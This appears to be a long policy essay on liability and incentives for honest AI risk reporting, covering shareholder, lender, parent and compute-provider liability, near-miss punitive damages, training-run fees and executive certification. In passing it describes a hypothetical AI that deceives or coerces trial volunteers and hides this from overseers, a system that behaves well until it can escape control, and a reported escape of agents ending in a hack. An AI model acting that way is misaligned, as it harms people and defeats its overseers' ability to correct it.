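The proposal covers damages, so on its own it would not help a regulator collect a fine for a false report. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a 1980 article by Stone that proposed removing limited liability for criminal penalties too. A similar rule for false risk reports could deter the small laboratory from the earlier example, which stood to gain $3 billion from understating its risk and could pay only $1 billion. If its shareholders could pay a $10 billion fine, the regulator would need to catch only 30% of false reports.

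### When bank shareholders owed double

Until the 1930s, most American states and federal banking law imposed *double liability* on bank shareholders. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Some states applied double or triple liability to other companies in the nineteenth century. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable without limit, in proportion to their holdings.

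Courts developed a procedure for obtaining a single judgment against all of a company's shareholders, who could then contest little more than how many shares they had owned. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, add that courts had little difficulty defeating schemes to avoid double liability for banks.

This history shows that companies can raise money from the public without full limited liability, and California's industry still grew. But shareholders in that period rarely faced tort claims, and Hansmann and Kraakman knew of no study of how hard the old rules were to administer or how much they changed companies' behaviour. Bank depositors' losses were also easy to read from the accounts, whereas victims of an AI catastrophe might spend years proving theirs.

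Double liability would be easier for investors to accept than unlimited liability, because they would know the most they could owe. In an earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion could gain $8 billion from a false report, with a 5% chance of getting caught and losing everything. If shareholders also had to pay up to the value of their shares towards the fine, their expected loss would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than the gain from lying. Unlike a bond, double liability would not tie up any cash. But the developer would still not take the $5 billion precaution, because it would save the owners only $2 billion.

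### Shareholders whom courts cannot reach

The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected that risky shares would end up with investors whom American courts could not reach. Some would hold too few shares to be worth suing, and others would live in countries that refused to enforce the judgments. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that federal law could put all the claims before one court and charge collection costs to shareholders who refused to pay, though they admitted that Congress would be hard to persuade.

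They found foreign shareholders harder to deal with. They suggested that at least 60% of the shareholders in a dangerous industry should be American residents, large institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that agreed to enforce the judgments. The 60% figure was arbitrary. They would exempt companies that bought a very large amount of insurance. For AI, such a rule could shut out foreign investment funds when developers need enormous sums for computers.

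*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) instead proposes that whoever controlled the company when it committed the wrong should be liable, even if that person owned no shares. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit rather than thousands. Owners anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who did not pay a judgment could no longer do business in the United States.

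LoPucki's rule might reach Anthropic's founders, who control just over half the votes on most matters put to shareholders. They could pay for only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe, and most of their wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares, which would already be worthless. But unlike a pension fund with 0.1% of the shares, they can influence what a risk report says. Liability for controllers would therefore add little to victims' compensation, but it might improve the honesty of risk reports more than the founders' potential losses suggest.

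The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (2025) describes another proposal, by the scholar Verstein, under which the state where a company is incorporated, rather than its shareholders, would compensate victims the company leaves unpaid. States could then tighten their rules for forming companies or require shareholders to cover the state's costs. If a state did neither, taxpayers would pay for the catastrophe, and the developer's owners would have no more to lose than before.

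### Why a liable lender can make a borrower careless

Making lenders liable can help victims, because a bank is easier to find than a large group of shareholders and usually has more money than a start-up. But *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that lender liability can also increase the number of accidents. A liable lender charges more for its loans to cover what it may have to pay victims. The borrower pays that extra amount only if it avoids an accident, because after one it has nothing left. The higher charge therefore reduces the borrower's incentive to avoid an accident.

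Suppose a start-up with no money of its own borrows $10 billion for a project that brings in $16 billion. The project has a 4% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Its founders can cut that to 2% through effort they would value at $100 million. The lender wants only to break even on average and cannot see whether the founders make the effort.

If the lender is not liable and has first claim on the money, it always gets its $10 billion back. The founders keep $6 billion if nothing goes wrong and nothing otherwise. Cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth $120 million to them, so they make the effort. If the lender must pay for all the harm that the start-up cannot, the result is different:

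| | Lender not liable | Lender liable for all unpaid harm |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment on the $10bn loan | $10bn | $13.9bn |
| Left for the founders without a catastrophe | $6bn | $2.1bn |
| What the effort saves the founders | $120m | $42m |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 2% | 4% |
| Paid to victims after a catastrophe | $6bn | $100bn |

Victims receive full compensation, but a catastrophe is twice as likely. Pitchford finds that partial liability works best. In this example, a lender that had to pay victims $50 billion would ask for $11 billion back. The founders would keep $5 billion, just enough to make the effort worthwhile, and victims would receive $55 billion.

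The result depends on the lender being unable to see what the borrower does. If it could check, a fully liable lender would insist on the effort, because halving the risk would save $2 billion. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, find that full liability leads to the right amount of lending and care when the lender can see the borrower's profits and precautions. They also object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given, whereas a liable lender might look for a richer borrower. In a reply to other critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a lender's wealth and bargaining power can reduce the harmful effect.

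Boyer and Laffont's model in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* gives mixed support for partial liability when banks lack full information about borrowers. If a bank can see a borrower's precautions but not its profits, full liability leads the bank to finance too few worthwhile projects. If the bank cannot see the precautions, full liability stops too many projects and still produces too little care. Partial liability can sometimes correct both problems, but in other cases the liability needed to make the bank pay for careful conduct is so high that the bank refuses to lend.

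Regulators should make lenders liable only to the extent that they can monitor the developer. To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a bank would need access to test results and engineers who can interpret them, because a balance sheet doesn't show that risk.

### Borrowing so that victims get nothing

In the 1990s, New York taxi owners kept accident victims from collecting damages by borrowing against their taxi permits, called medallions. A medallion was worth about $275,000, but the debt was often so large that nothing remained for victims. Large owners also split their fleets into companies with two or three medallions each. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2005) describe a man who was permanently disabled in an accident. A jury awarded him $3.2 million, but he settled for $132,000.

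Che and Spier use a simplified taxi business to compare ways of ranking the claims. The owner borrows $300 for a medallion, which keeps its value, and earns another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The owner can cut its probability from 20% to 10% with effort worth $18.

If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it charges no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 and is worth making. If victims have first claim, the lender may lose its money, so it asks for $333 instead of $300. That leaves the owner with only $167 to lose, and the effort is no longer worthwhile because it saves only $16.70.

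Putting lenders first would therefore be better if owners borrowed only what the business needed. But the owner can borrow another $200 against the taxi's earnings and spend it before any accident, which leaves nothing for victims and gives the owner no reason to take care. Ranking victims first prevents this because extra borrowing no longer reduces what they receive.

Che and Spier propose giving lenders first claim only up to the amount the business needs, here $300, and ranking any further loans behind victims' claims. Contrary to Pitchford's result, they also find that lender liability can do some good because it discourages excessive borrowing. Lender liability still does no better than ranking victims first, and it does worse if the harm exceeds everything the firm has.

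An AI developer can keep assets from victims without borrowing. Che and Spier note that a firm can sell its equipment and rent it back, which keeps the equipment out of any bankruptcy. A developer that rents its computers has little hardware for victims to seize, and it may also owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ranking victims ahead of suppliers would change this. In the earlier example of a failed developer with $200 billion in cash, victims received $133 billion and suppliers received $67 billion. If victims came first, they would receive the full $200 billion and suppliers would receive nothing. Suppliers would then have a reason to ask about the risk of catastrophe before signing long contracts, though they would probably also charge more. Hansmann and Kraakman would put suppliers and lenders first, but only because under their plan victims could collect the rest from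 shareholders.

### When a parent company pays for its subsidiary

A parent company usually has limited liability, like any other shareholder. American courts ignore the legal separation between parent and subsidiary (*pierce the corporate veil*) only in unusual cases. They look for signs such as mixed funds, neglected corporate formalities and a subsidiary set up with far too little money. They usually also require some fraud or injustice, and they do not treat dangerous work and common ownership as sufficient grounds.

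The Superfund law of 1980, which makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up, led some federal appeals courts to hold parent companies liable more readily. But in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable only if a court can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility.

The ruling changed the law in regions whose courts had been stricter with parent companies, and changed it little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries in the two groups of regions before and after 1998. Where parents gained protection, subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Production did not change, but the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. In slides on the study, Sussman (2019) reports that production-related pollution-control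 measures fell by 15% to 17%.

Akey and Appel found that less solvent subsidiaries accounted for the rise in emissions. Shavell's model would predict this, since solvent subsidiaries could pay for their own clean-ups. The study measures routine pollution, so it cannot show how parent companies would treat a danger that might never happen.

Parent liability could matter a great deal for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. If SpaceX had to pay for a catastrophe that xAI caused, victims could collect from SpaceX's rocket business and the proceeds of its $75 billion share offering. SpaceX's managers would also have more reason to question a reassuring risk report from xAI. Under the *Bestfoods* approach, however, a parent risks becoming liable if it takes over its subsidiary's safety decisions, which gives it a reason to stay out of them. To remove that incentive, the law would have to hold parents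 liable whether or not they got involved.

A rule that applied only to wholly owned subsidiaries would be easy to avoid. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that a parent could sell 5% of the subsidiary's shares to the public. It could also sell the dangerous business entirely or hire an independent company to do the work.

Oil companies and shippers shifted some of their spill risk to other companies when the United States tightened liability for oil spills in 1990. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that at least one oil company transferred ownership of its oil to another firm while the oil was at sea. Shell and Elf said they would send less oil to the United States in their own ships. The share of ocean-going tankers in American trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, though much of the increase may have come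 before the new law. Che and Spier cite a study by Brooks that found that oil companies instead brought more of their transport in-house, perhaps to control safety more closely.

### What compute providers know and can stop

Leading AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can often recognise a large training run and estimate the number of computing operations. Whether SB 53 and the EU's AI Act cover a model depends on that number. A cloud company could therefore help expose a developer that understated the size of its model.

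A cloud provider usually cannot tell whether a developer's model is dangerous. Contracts and encryption limit its access to customers' data, and it does not normally receive the results of their safety tests. It might notice that a developer had used almost no computing power in the weeks when it claimed to have run large tests, but not that the developer had left the worst result out of its report. A chip maker knows even less once it has sold the chips.

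Cloud companies have more power over AI developers than knowledge of their work. They can switch off a developer's machines almost at once, and the developer could not quickly move a huge training run elsewhere. A chip maker can refuse new deliveries. Either company would lose revenue by cutting off a developer, and might owe damages for breach of contract if its suspicions proved wrong.

Most proposals for compute providers would require them to identify and monitor their customers, but not to pay for harm those customers cause. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the most powerful models and to be able to shut those customers' models down. Hansmann and Kraakman went further for oil tankers, suggesting that companies that produced, owned or were due to receive the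 oil be jointly liable for spills, so that they would gain nothing by hiring a shipper with no money. LoPucki's rule would make a cloud company liable only if it controlled the developer.

If cloud companies had to cover the $800 billion that Anthropic could not pay, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would cost them an average of $8 billion a year. They would presumably add this to the price of computing power. If Anthropic's $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments ran for ten years, its yearly bill would rise by about 9%. As in Pitchford's model, the developer would pay the surcharge whether or not it was careful, unless the supplier could tell whether it was.

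Spreading liability over many suppliers weakens each one's reason to inspect. If seven suppliers shared the $800 billion equally, each would expect to pay about $1.1 billion a year. An inspection that halved the risk would save the group $4 billion a year, but the supplier that paid for it would save less than $0.6 billion. Each might wait for another to act, and after a catastrophe they would argue over who should have noticed the danger. Making one main cloud provider responsible for inspections, with the others sharing the cost, would avoid some of these problems.

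### One company as supplier, investor and rival

Anthropic's suppliers also own part of the company. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, reports that Google, Nvidia and AMD led a group of companies buying $26 billion of shares alongside the November 2026 public offering. The others were Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC was also investing in OpenAI. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it through its Gemini models.

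If a law made investors, suppliers and rivals all liable, a company with $300 billion that was all three could still pay only $300 billion. It could have less than that after the developer failed, because its shares in the developer would be worthless and the developer would have stopped paying it for computing power. A regulator that added up what each group could pay would count this company's money three times and greatly overestimate what victims would receive.

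These ties also affect whether such a company would expose a false report. If the developer had to delay a release, the company would benefit as a rival, but it would lose sales as a supplier and part of its investment as a shareholder. If it owned 10% of Anthropic, and an honest report cut Anthropic's value by 4%, or about $70 billion, the company would lose $7 billion. If the report led to safeguards that lowered the yearly chance of the $1,000 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the company's expected loss on its shares would fall by $1.7 billion a year. Under proportional liability for the unpaid $800 billion, the safeguards would save it another $0.8 billion a year on average.

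A patient investor might therefore prefer the honest report, since the savings would exceed the initial loss within three years. But the investor would gain more by persuading Anthropic to add the safeguards quietly and leave the public report unchanged. Extended liability gives a backer a reason to want a safer model, but not necessarily a more truthful report to the regulator.

### Backers who would rather not know

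In the 1980s, lenders to polluting companies could become liable for clean-up costs by monitoring their borrowers closely. Under the Superfund law, a lender was generally exempt from these costs if it did not take part in managing the site. Boyer and Laffont describe *United States v. Mirabile*, in which three lenders had financed businesses at a polluted site. The court found that Mellon Bank could be liable because its employees had set up a reporting system and regularly visited the site. The other two lenders had been less involved and escaped liability. The ruling gave banks a reason to stop visiting their borrowers' sites.

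The appeals court in the *Fleet Factors* case tried to reverse that incentive in 1990. It said a lender could be liable if it was involved enough to influence how a borrower handled hazardous waste, even if it had never used that influence. The judges expected lenders to investigate borrowers' waste systems before lending and to insist on good practice afterwards. But lenders could also avoid liability by having less influence, and many worried that ordinary supervision of a loan would expose them. Later courts were more lenient. In one case, a bank was not liable even though it had approved the borrower's outside consultants and replaced the borrower's chief executive. Congress settled the question in 1996 by making lenders liable only if they actually participated in management.

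An AI investor with a seat on the developer's board would face the same choice. If investors were liable only for dangers they knew about or could have stopped, the investor might give up the seat and ask not to receive test results. A cloud company might likewise stop monitoring how customers used its machines. Making investors and cloud companies liable regardless of what they knew would give them a reason to pay for inspections. Pitchford's model supports capping that liability, since inspections would never reveal everything.

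Even backers who investigated might withhold the results, because they would share in the profits from a report that understated the risks. A regulator could require backers to disclose any safety findings and fine those that concealed them. An investor with $200 billion can pay a fine that would bankrupt a small laboratory, but the regulator would still have to find out what the investor knew.

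## Charging for risk before a catastrophe happens

Making investors and suppliers liable adds people who can pay, but they pay only after a catastrophe, when all of them may be ruined. A developer could instead pay for the risk of a catastrophe earlier, while it is solvent and the courts still work. A jury could add the cost of that risk to the damages for a much smaller accident, or the government could charge a fee before the developer trains a model.

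### Punitive damages for a near miss

A *near miss* is an incident with limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Weil would add the expected harm, $2 billion, as punitive damages, which is $20 million for each victim.

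A case qualifies only if the precautions that would have prevented the small harm also tend to reduce the large risk. A chatbot that invents a refund policy would probably not qualify. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which ended in the hack of Hugging Face, is a better candidate, because stronger containment might have prevented the hack and might also prevent a much worse escape.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for dividing the charge among victims:

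S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own harm, and C_T is all the payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the large risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average across all the payable harms.

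To estimate N, evaluators would list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system was capable of causing it that way and, if so, how likely it was to do so. The total is a lower bound, since evaluators may miss some dangers. They can use the incident to decide which dangers to study, but they should not raise their estimates because of it. N is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, given what the developer knew or should have known.

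The court also has to decide which harms are too large for a developer to pay for. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says current insurance policies cover up to around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold for what counts as too large and let a developer raise it by showing that it could buy more insurance.

### How the award grows with the risk

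Suppose an incident does $50 million of harm, and the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The added award for that risk is $1 billion, which brings the total to $1.05 billion. At its October 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in less than five days.

That award is large enough only if a near miss was sure to happen. If the $50 million incident had a one in five chance of happening, the expected payable harm was $10 million. The victims' actual harm is five times that, so the formula gives $5 billion. Weil suggests that courts could use the actual harm in place of the expected payable harm, because it is easier to measure. But the award would then be $1 billion, and a developer deciding whether to release the system would face an average penalty of only $200 million.

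| Chance of a $10,000bn catastrophe | Added award if a near miss was certain | Added award if the chance of a near miss was one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $5bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10bn | $50bn |
| 1% | $100bn | $500bn |
| 3% | $300bn | $1,500bn |

A developer with $200 billion in reachable assets could pay any award in the first two rows. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, it could pay only if a near miss had been certain, and at 3% it could not pay in either case. Weil accepts in the AXRP interview that a 50% chance of catastrophe would make the award too big, but the table shows that this developer would be unable to pay at much lower probabilities.

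Within those limits, the charge could give a developer with $100 billion a reason to take the $5 billion precaution that it skipped under ordinary strict liability. If the chance of a near miss were one in five with or without the precaution, halving the 2% risk of a $1,000 billion catastrophe would cut the punitive damages from $100 billion to $50 billion and save the developer $10 billion on average. If the chance of a near miss were one in ten, the damages would be $200 billion without the precaution and $100 billion with it. The developer would lose everything either way, so the precaution would save it nothing in punitive damages.

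### Constitutional limits

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes dropping that requirement. He also proposes strict liability, because nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system, so victims would struggle to name a precaution the developer should have taken. He told AXRP that courts could adopt strict liability without a radical change in the law but were unlikely to reform punitive damages, so legislatures would probably have to act. He also conceded that legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they change liability law.

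Even a statute would have to satisfy constitutional due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would do so. The $1 billion award is 20 times the ordinary damages, and the one in the clinical trial example is 200 times. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a critical chapter on the case, argues that the Court's ratios are guidelines and that an award's size should depend on what punishment and deterrence require, which has no systematic relation to the plaintiff's losses.

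A bigger obstacle is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007, published by Justia), in which the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in ordinary damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged it to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. Under the ruling, juries may consider harm that the company could have done, but only to the plaintiff. They may consider danger to the public only as evidence of how badly the company behaved. Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people, so a jury could not punish a company for it directly.

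Colby (2008) calls the ruling revolutionary, because American courts had routinely used punitive damages to punish harm to society as a whole. Weil thinks a statute could help by giving developers fair warning of what they might owe. But the Court also objected that a company cannot defend itself against claims by people who are not in court, and fair warning does not solve that problem. A legislature might do better to make the charge a civil fine paid to the state, although the Constitution also limits the size of fines.

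### Juries and tiny probabilities

If one expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the jury has to choose between awards of $10 million and $10 billion. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He adds in the AXRP interview that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average.

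That is true only while the developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets would pay $60 billion on average, because it could pay only $100 billion of the larger award.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that would raise damages for each item an incident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that each match can be judged with a simple yes or no.

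Juries would also have to put a value on deaths. Wrongful-death law in almost every state counts the losses of surviving relatives but not the value of life to the person who died. Weil says that, taken literally, this would mean zero damages for a quick and painless human extinction. He doesn't expect courts to go that far, but he would change the statutes. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the $10,000 billion in the example represents about a million deaths.

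### Dangers that give no warning

Near-miss damages can't deter a developer that expects no near misses. In Noema, Weil describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, so its developer might never face a lawsuit before the catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges that his scheme would not work for such risks. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, would have to accept the risk before release.

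A developer might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. A commenter on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) raised a version of this objection, and Weil agreed that it was a real problem. His formula partly addresses it. If a developer cuts the expected number of equally harmful incidents from ten to two and leaves N at $1 billion, the award for each one rises from $100 million to $500 million, so the developer saves nothing on punitive damages. Weil would also give heavy weight to E_P, so that an injury with little connection to the large risk would bring a small award. But a developer that eliminated every small incident would pay no punitive damages, and one that made them very rare would face awards too large to collect.

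A developer could also avoid punitive damages by settling secretly with the victims. Weil proposes sending part of these damages to a fund for AI safety. If the fund were due three-quarters of a $1 billion punitive award, the victims could expect at most $300 million at trial, including their ordinary damages. A developer that settled for slightly more would save about $750 million. To prevent this, the law would need to give the fund a claim that the victims could not settle.

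### A government premium for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects near-miss damages to be such a noisy signal that some developers would rather invest in lawyers than in safety. He proposes a compulsory government scheme for catastrophes that private insurers will not cover. He argues that a government should collect money from developers in advance because it may end up paying for a rescue anyway.

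Under Trout's plan, an agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do. It would also survey experts, perhaps every year, on how likely those disasters were for models trained with different amounts of computing power. Developers above a set threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on these estimates, and the money would help fund safety research.

If the fee equalled the expected harm, a developer would pay $1 billion for a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, whether or not a near miss occurred. For a 3% chance, it would pay $300 billion. A developer that could not raise the money could not train the model, so its limited assets would not protect it from the charge. The fee might also stop some models whose benefits to users outweighed the danger.

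Trout would pay the experts using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert would give an answer and predict everyone else's, and would earn more if their answer proved more common than the group had predicted. An expert who believes that enough of the others are honest does best financially by answering honestly. Developers would take part too, but they could lower their fees by understating the danger. Trout would therefore make most of the respondents independent and might ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee.

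Independent experts would still know little about a developer's internal tests, so they would probably rely on its risk report. If a reassuring report lowered their estimate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the developer would save $1 billion on each training run. The fee would therefore increase the gain from understating risk, and the government would still need a separate penalty for false reports.

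Weil objects that AI risk is hard to tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one AI model can be much more dangerous than another of the same size. Trout similarly criticizes the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover. Those fees depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so the only precaution they rewarded was building a smaller reactor. Trout's own fee would have the same weakness if it depended only on computing power. To reward the $5 billion precaution, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards.

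Both men later contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which leaves part of their disagreement unresolved. Limiting punitive damages would make AI developers easier to insure, but expanding them, as Weil wants, would charge developers for more of the risk.

### When a frank report becomes evidence

Near-miss damages depend on what the developer knew or should have known, and its own risk report is obvious evidence of that. Suppose a developer reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a near miss follows. The victims' lawyers show the jury that figure, and the jury adds $10 billion to the award. If the developer had reported 1 in 100,000 and the jury had believed it, the jury would have added only $100 million. The victims could argue that a competent developer would have known the risk was higher, but they would have to prove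 it without the developer's own estimate to support them.

A frank report is already risky for a developer under current law, because it may help victims prove recklessness. Under Weil's reform, the report would matter less in deciding whether the developer owes punitive damages, but more in deciding how much it owes. Trout and colleagues, who warn that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, want governments to change both liability law and the rules on which documents companies must hand over in a lawsuit.

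Courts could charge developers less for risks they disclosed in advance and more for risks they concealed. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and a developer that reports 1 in 100,000 has a one in five chance of being exposed at trial. After a near miss, that developer would expect to pay about $2.1 billion, while an honest developer would expect to pay $10 billion. Cutting the award for a disclosed risk to $2 billion would make honesty cheaper than concealment, but the honest developer would then pay for only a fifth of the risk it created. Raising the award for a concealed risk to $50 billion would also make honesty cheaper, and the honest developer would still pay the full $10 billion.

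The higher award for concealment stops working when the risk is large. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the full award is $100 billion, so the higher award would have to be about $500 billion. A developer with $200 billion that hid the risk would expect to lose only about $40 billion. To make honesty cheaper, a court would have to cut the award for a disclosed risk by 60%, which would also weaken the developer's incentive to take care. Discounts for companies that report their own violations involve the same trade-off.

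A discount could also lead developers to list every imaginable danger in vague terms, as companies do when they sell shares. Courts could reserve the discount for developers that stated a probability and published the test results supporting it.

Legislators could instead stop victims from using a developer's risk estimate in court, while letting them see the test results. The developer would have less to fear from stating an honest figure, because the jury would judge the risk from the tests. The developer could still avoid producing damaging evidence by not running a test, so legislators might also require juries to assume the worst about any standard test it skipped.

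## Personal certification by executives

Every penalty considered so far takes money from a developer or from another company with a stake in it. A legislature could also punish the people responsible for the risk report. Under *certification*, a named executive signs a statement that the report is true and faces a fine or prison if it is not. The executive has their own money and freedom to lose, even if the company could never pay for a catastrophe.

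A chief executive cannot check every test, so certification usually relies on a chain of signatures. The engineers who ran a test certify that their results are complete, the head of safety signs for the whole team, and the chief executive relies on those signatures when signing the report for the regulator. The lower signatures, called *sub-certifications*, record who vouched for what. If an engineer refuses to sign, managers also learn of a possible problem before the report goes out.

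### What American executives already sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue or misleading statement of an important fact and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a civil case over a false certification.

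Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate and adds criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the executive wilfully makes the false certification, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

Researchers disagree about how much these signatures achieved. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of almost 950 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices barely reacted, suggesting that investors had learned nothing. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose when executives signed early, most of all at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. An AI developer's safety tests are also hard for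 outsiders to judge, so readers might learn more from a signature there than from one at an ordinary manufacturer.

Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that accounts became more cautious after the Act, with companies recognising losses sooner and making fewer accounting choices that raised profits. But Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that as companies relied less on accounting choices to raise reported profits, they relied more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. A developer whose executives feared signing a false report might likewise drop a worrying test instead of misreporting its result. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and made companies test their internal controls, so neither study can show how much of the change came from the signatures.

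### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy knew. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

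The certificate still helped to expose the fraud. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, at first refused to sign the accounts in August 2002. Scrushy persuaded him to sign, but Smith went to the authorities the following March. The threat of prison influenced Smith, a subordinate who had to sign, even though prosecutors could not convict Scrushy.

A judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered Scrushy to pay HealthSouth $2.9 billion. The award was many times his fortune, so he was judgment-proof too.

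A chain of sub-certifications can help a chief executive claim ignorance, because the executive can point to signed assurances from subordinates. The claim can be harder to make if the chain also records what each person was told. At an AI developer, for example, the head of safety could attach the worst test results to the certificate and have the chief executive initial them.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

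Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, ties accountability to a manager's job rather than to a particular document. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

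Regulators have punished few people under the UK's Senior Managers Regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on a letter from TSB's supplier about the supplier's readiness without questioning it enough. A head of AI safety who passed on a colleague's assurance without reading it could be similarly at fault.

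A second case against Staley concerned a letter that Barclays sent the Financial Conduct Authority in 2019, which gave a misleading account of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator found that Staley had recklessly approved the letter, banned him from senior jobs in finance and fined him £1.8 million. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and cut the fine to £1.1 million. The investigators had emails that contradicted the letter, but an AI regulator might not have similar evidence about a disputed risk estimate.

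A small number of fines could mean that managers behave well or that regulators find cases too hard to prove. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95% of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working.

### Fining someone who gains a billion

Suppose an executive owns 2% of a developer worth $1 trillion. If an understated risk report raises the company's value by 5%, the executive gains $1 billion. The maximum Sarbanes-Oxley fine of $5 million is 0.5% of that gain, so it would not deter the executive even if detection were certain.

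A legislature could allow much larger fines, but the honesty condition would still require the chance of detection to be at least the signatory's gain from a false report divided by the amount the fine can collect. The founder in the table below is the executive in the example, and the other two rows use invented figures. Wealth includes the gain from the false report.

| Signatory | Wealth | Gain from understating | Detection needed if the fine takes everything | Detection needed if half the wealth is out of reach | Detection needed with a $5m maximum fine |
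|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 2% | $21bn | $1bn | 4.8% | 9.5% | No chance is high enough |
| Hired chief executive | $200m | $40m | 20% | 40% | No chance is high enough |
| Head of safety | $3m | $1.5m | 50% | 100% | 50% |

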